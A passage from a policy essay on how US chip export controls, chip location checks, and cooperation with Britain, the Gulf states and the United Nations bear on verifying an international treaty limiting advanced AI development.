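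Export restrictions may also make limits harder to verify later. Trump remarked that if America won't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Verification is easiest while nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories in friendly countries. A separate Chinese industry would add factories that only Beijing could open to inspectors, and chips that do not appear in American records. Continuing to sell would at best slow that change, because China already wants to supply itself. Every chip sold would also add to what Chinese developers can train.

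Export controls would be more useful to a treaty if Washington were willing to relax them in exchange for inspections. MIRI's draft treaty lets only members buy AI chips, so a country that accepted inspections would gain a secure supply. The United States could make China a similar offer, licensing more chips as inspections proved reliable. Beijing would need to believe that the licences would last, which it has reason to doubt after four years of changing rules.

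Members of Congress have mostly wanted to tighten the controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location and would make sellers report chips that had been diverted. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend the controls to computing power rented over the internet. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block large chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. All three would help maintain the controls, as Amodei wants.

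Location checks would be the most useful of these for an international agreement, since inspectors would also need to know where chips are. China would be more likely to accept the checks if inspectors from both countries received location data from chips in both.

### Britain, Europe, the Gulf and the United Nations

The United States and China could start an agreement alone, but running it would require the cooperation of the countries that make or host the chips. The limit would weaken if the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea kept supplying chips or chipmaking machines to a country that had refused to join. The European Union can also make access to its market depend on compliance.

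Britain has contributed by bringing governments together and testing models. At its Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the United States, China, the European Union, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain's AI Security Institute has experience in evaluating frontier models, which a joint inspectorate would need. But China might not accept a close American ally as neutral, so British experts would probably have to work alongside Chinese ones.

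The Gulf states have money and energy, and they want computing power. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Clusters of that size would need inspectors from the first day of a treaty like MIRI's. If the Gulf states stayed outside it, companies from member states could rent chips there to escape the limits. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, fewer American-run chips will go to the Gulf, but its governments may turn to Chinese suppliers, whose sites would be harder for the United States to monitor.

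The United Nations could give countries other than the United States and China a say. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Such a panel could assess whether the conditions for lifting a ban had been met, though it has no power to inspect anyone. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. The Trump administration told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. While both governments hold these positions, a limit is more likely to begin with a deal between them, which other states could join later. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
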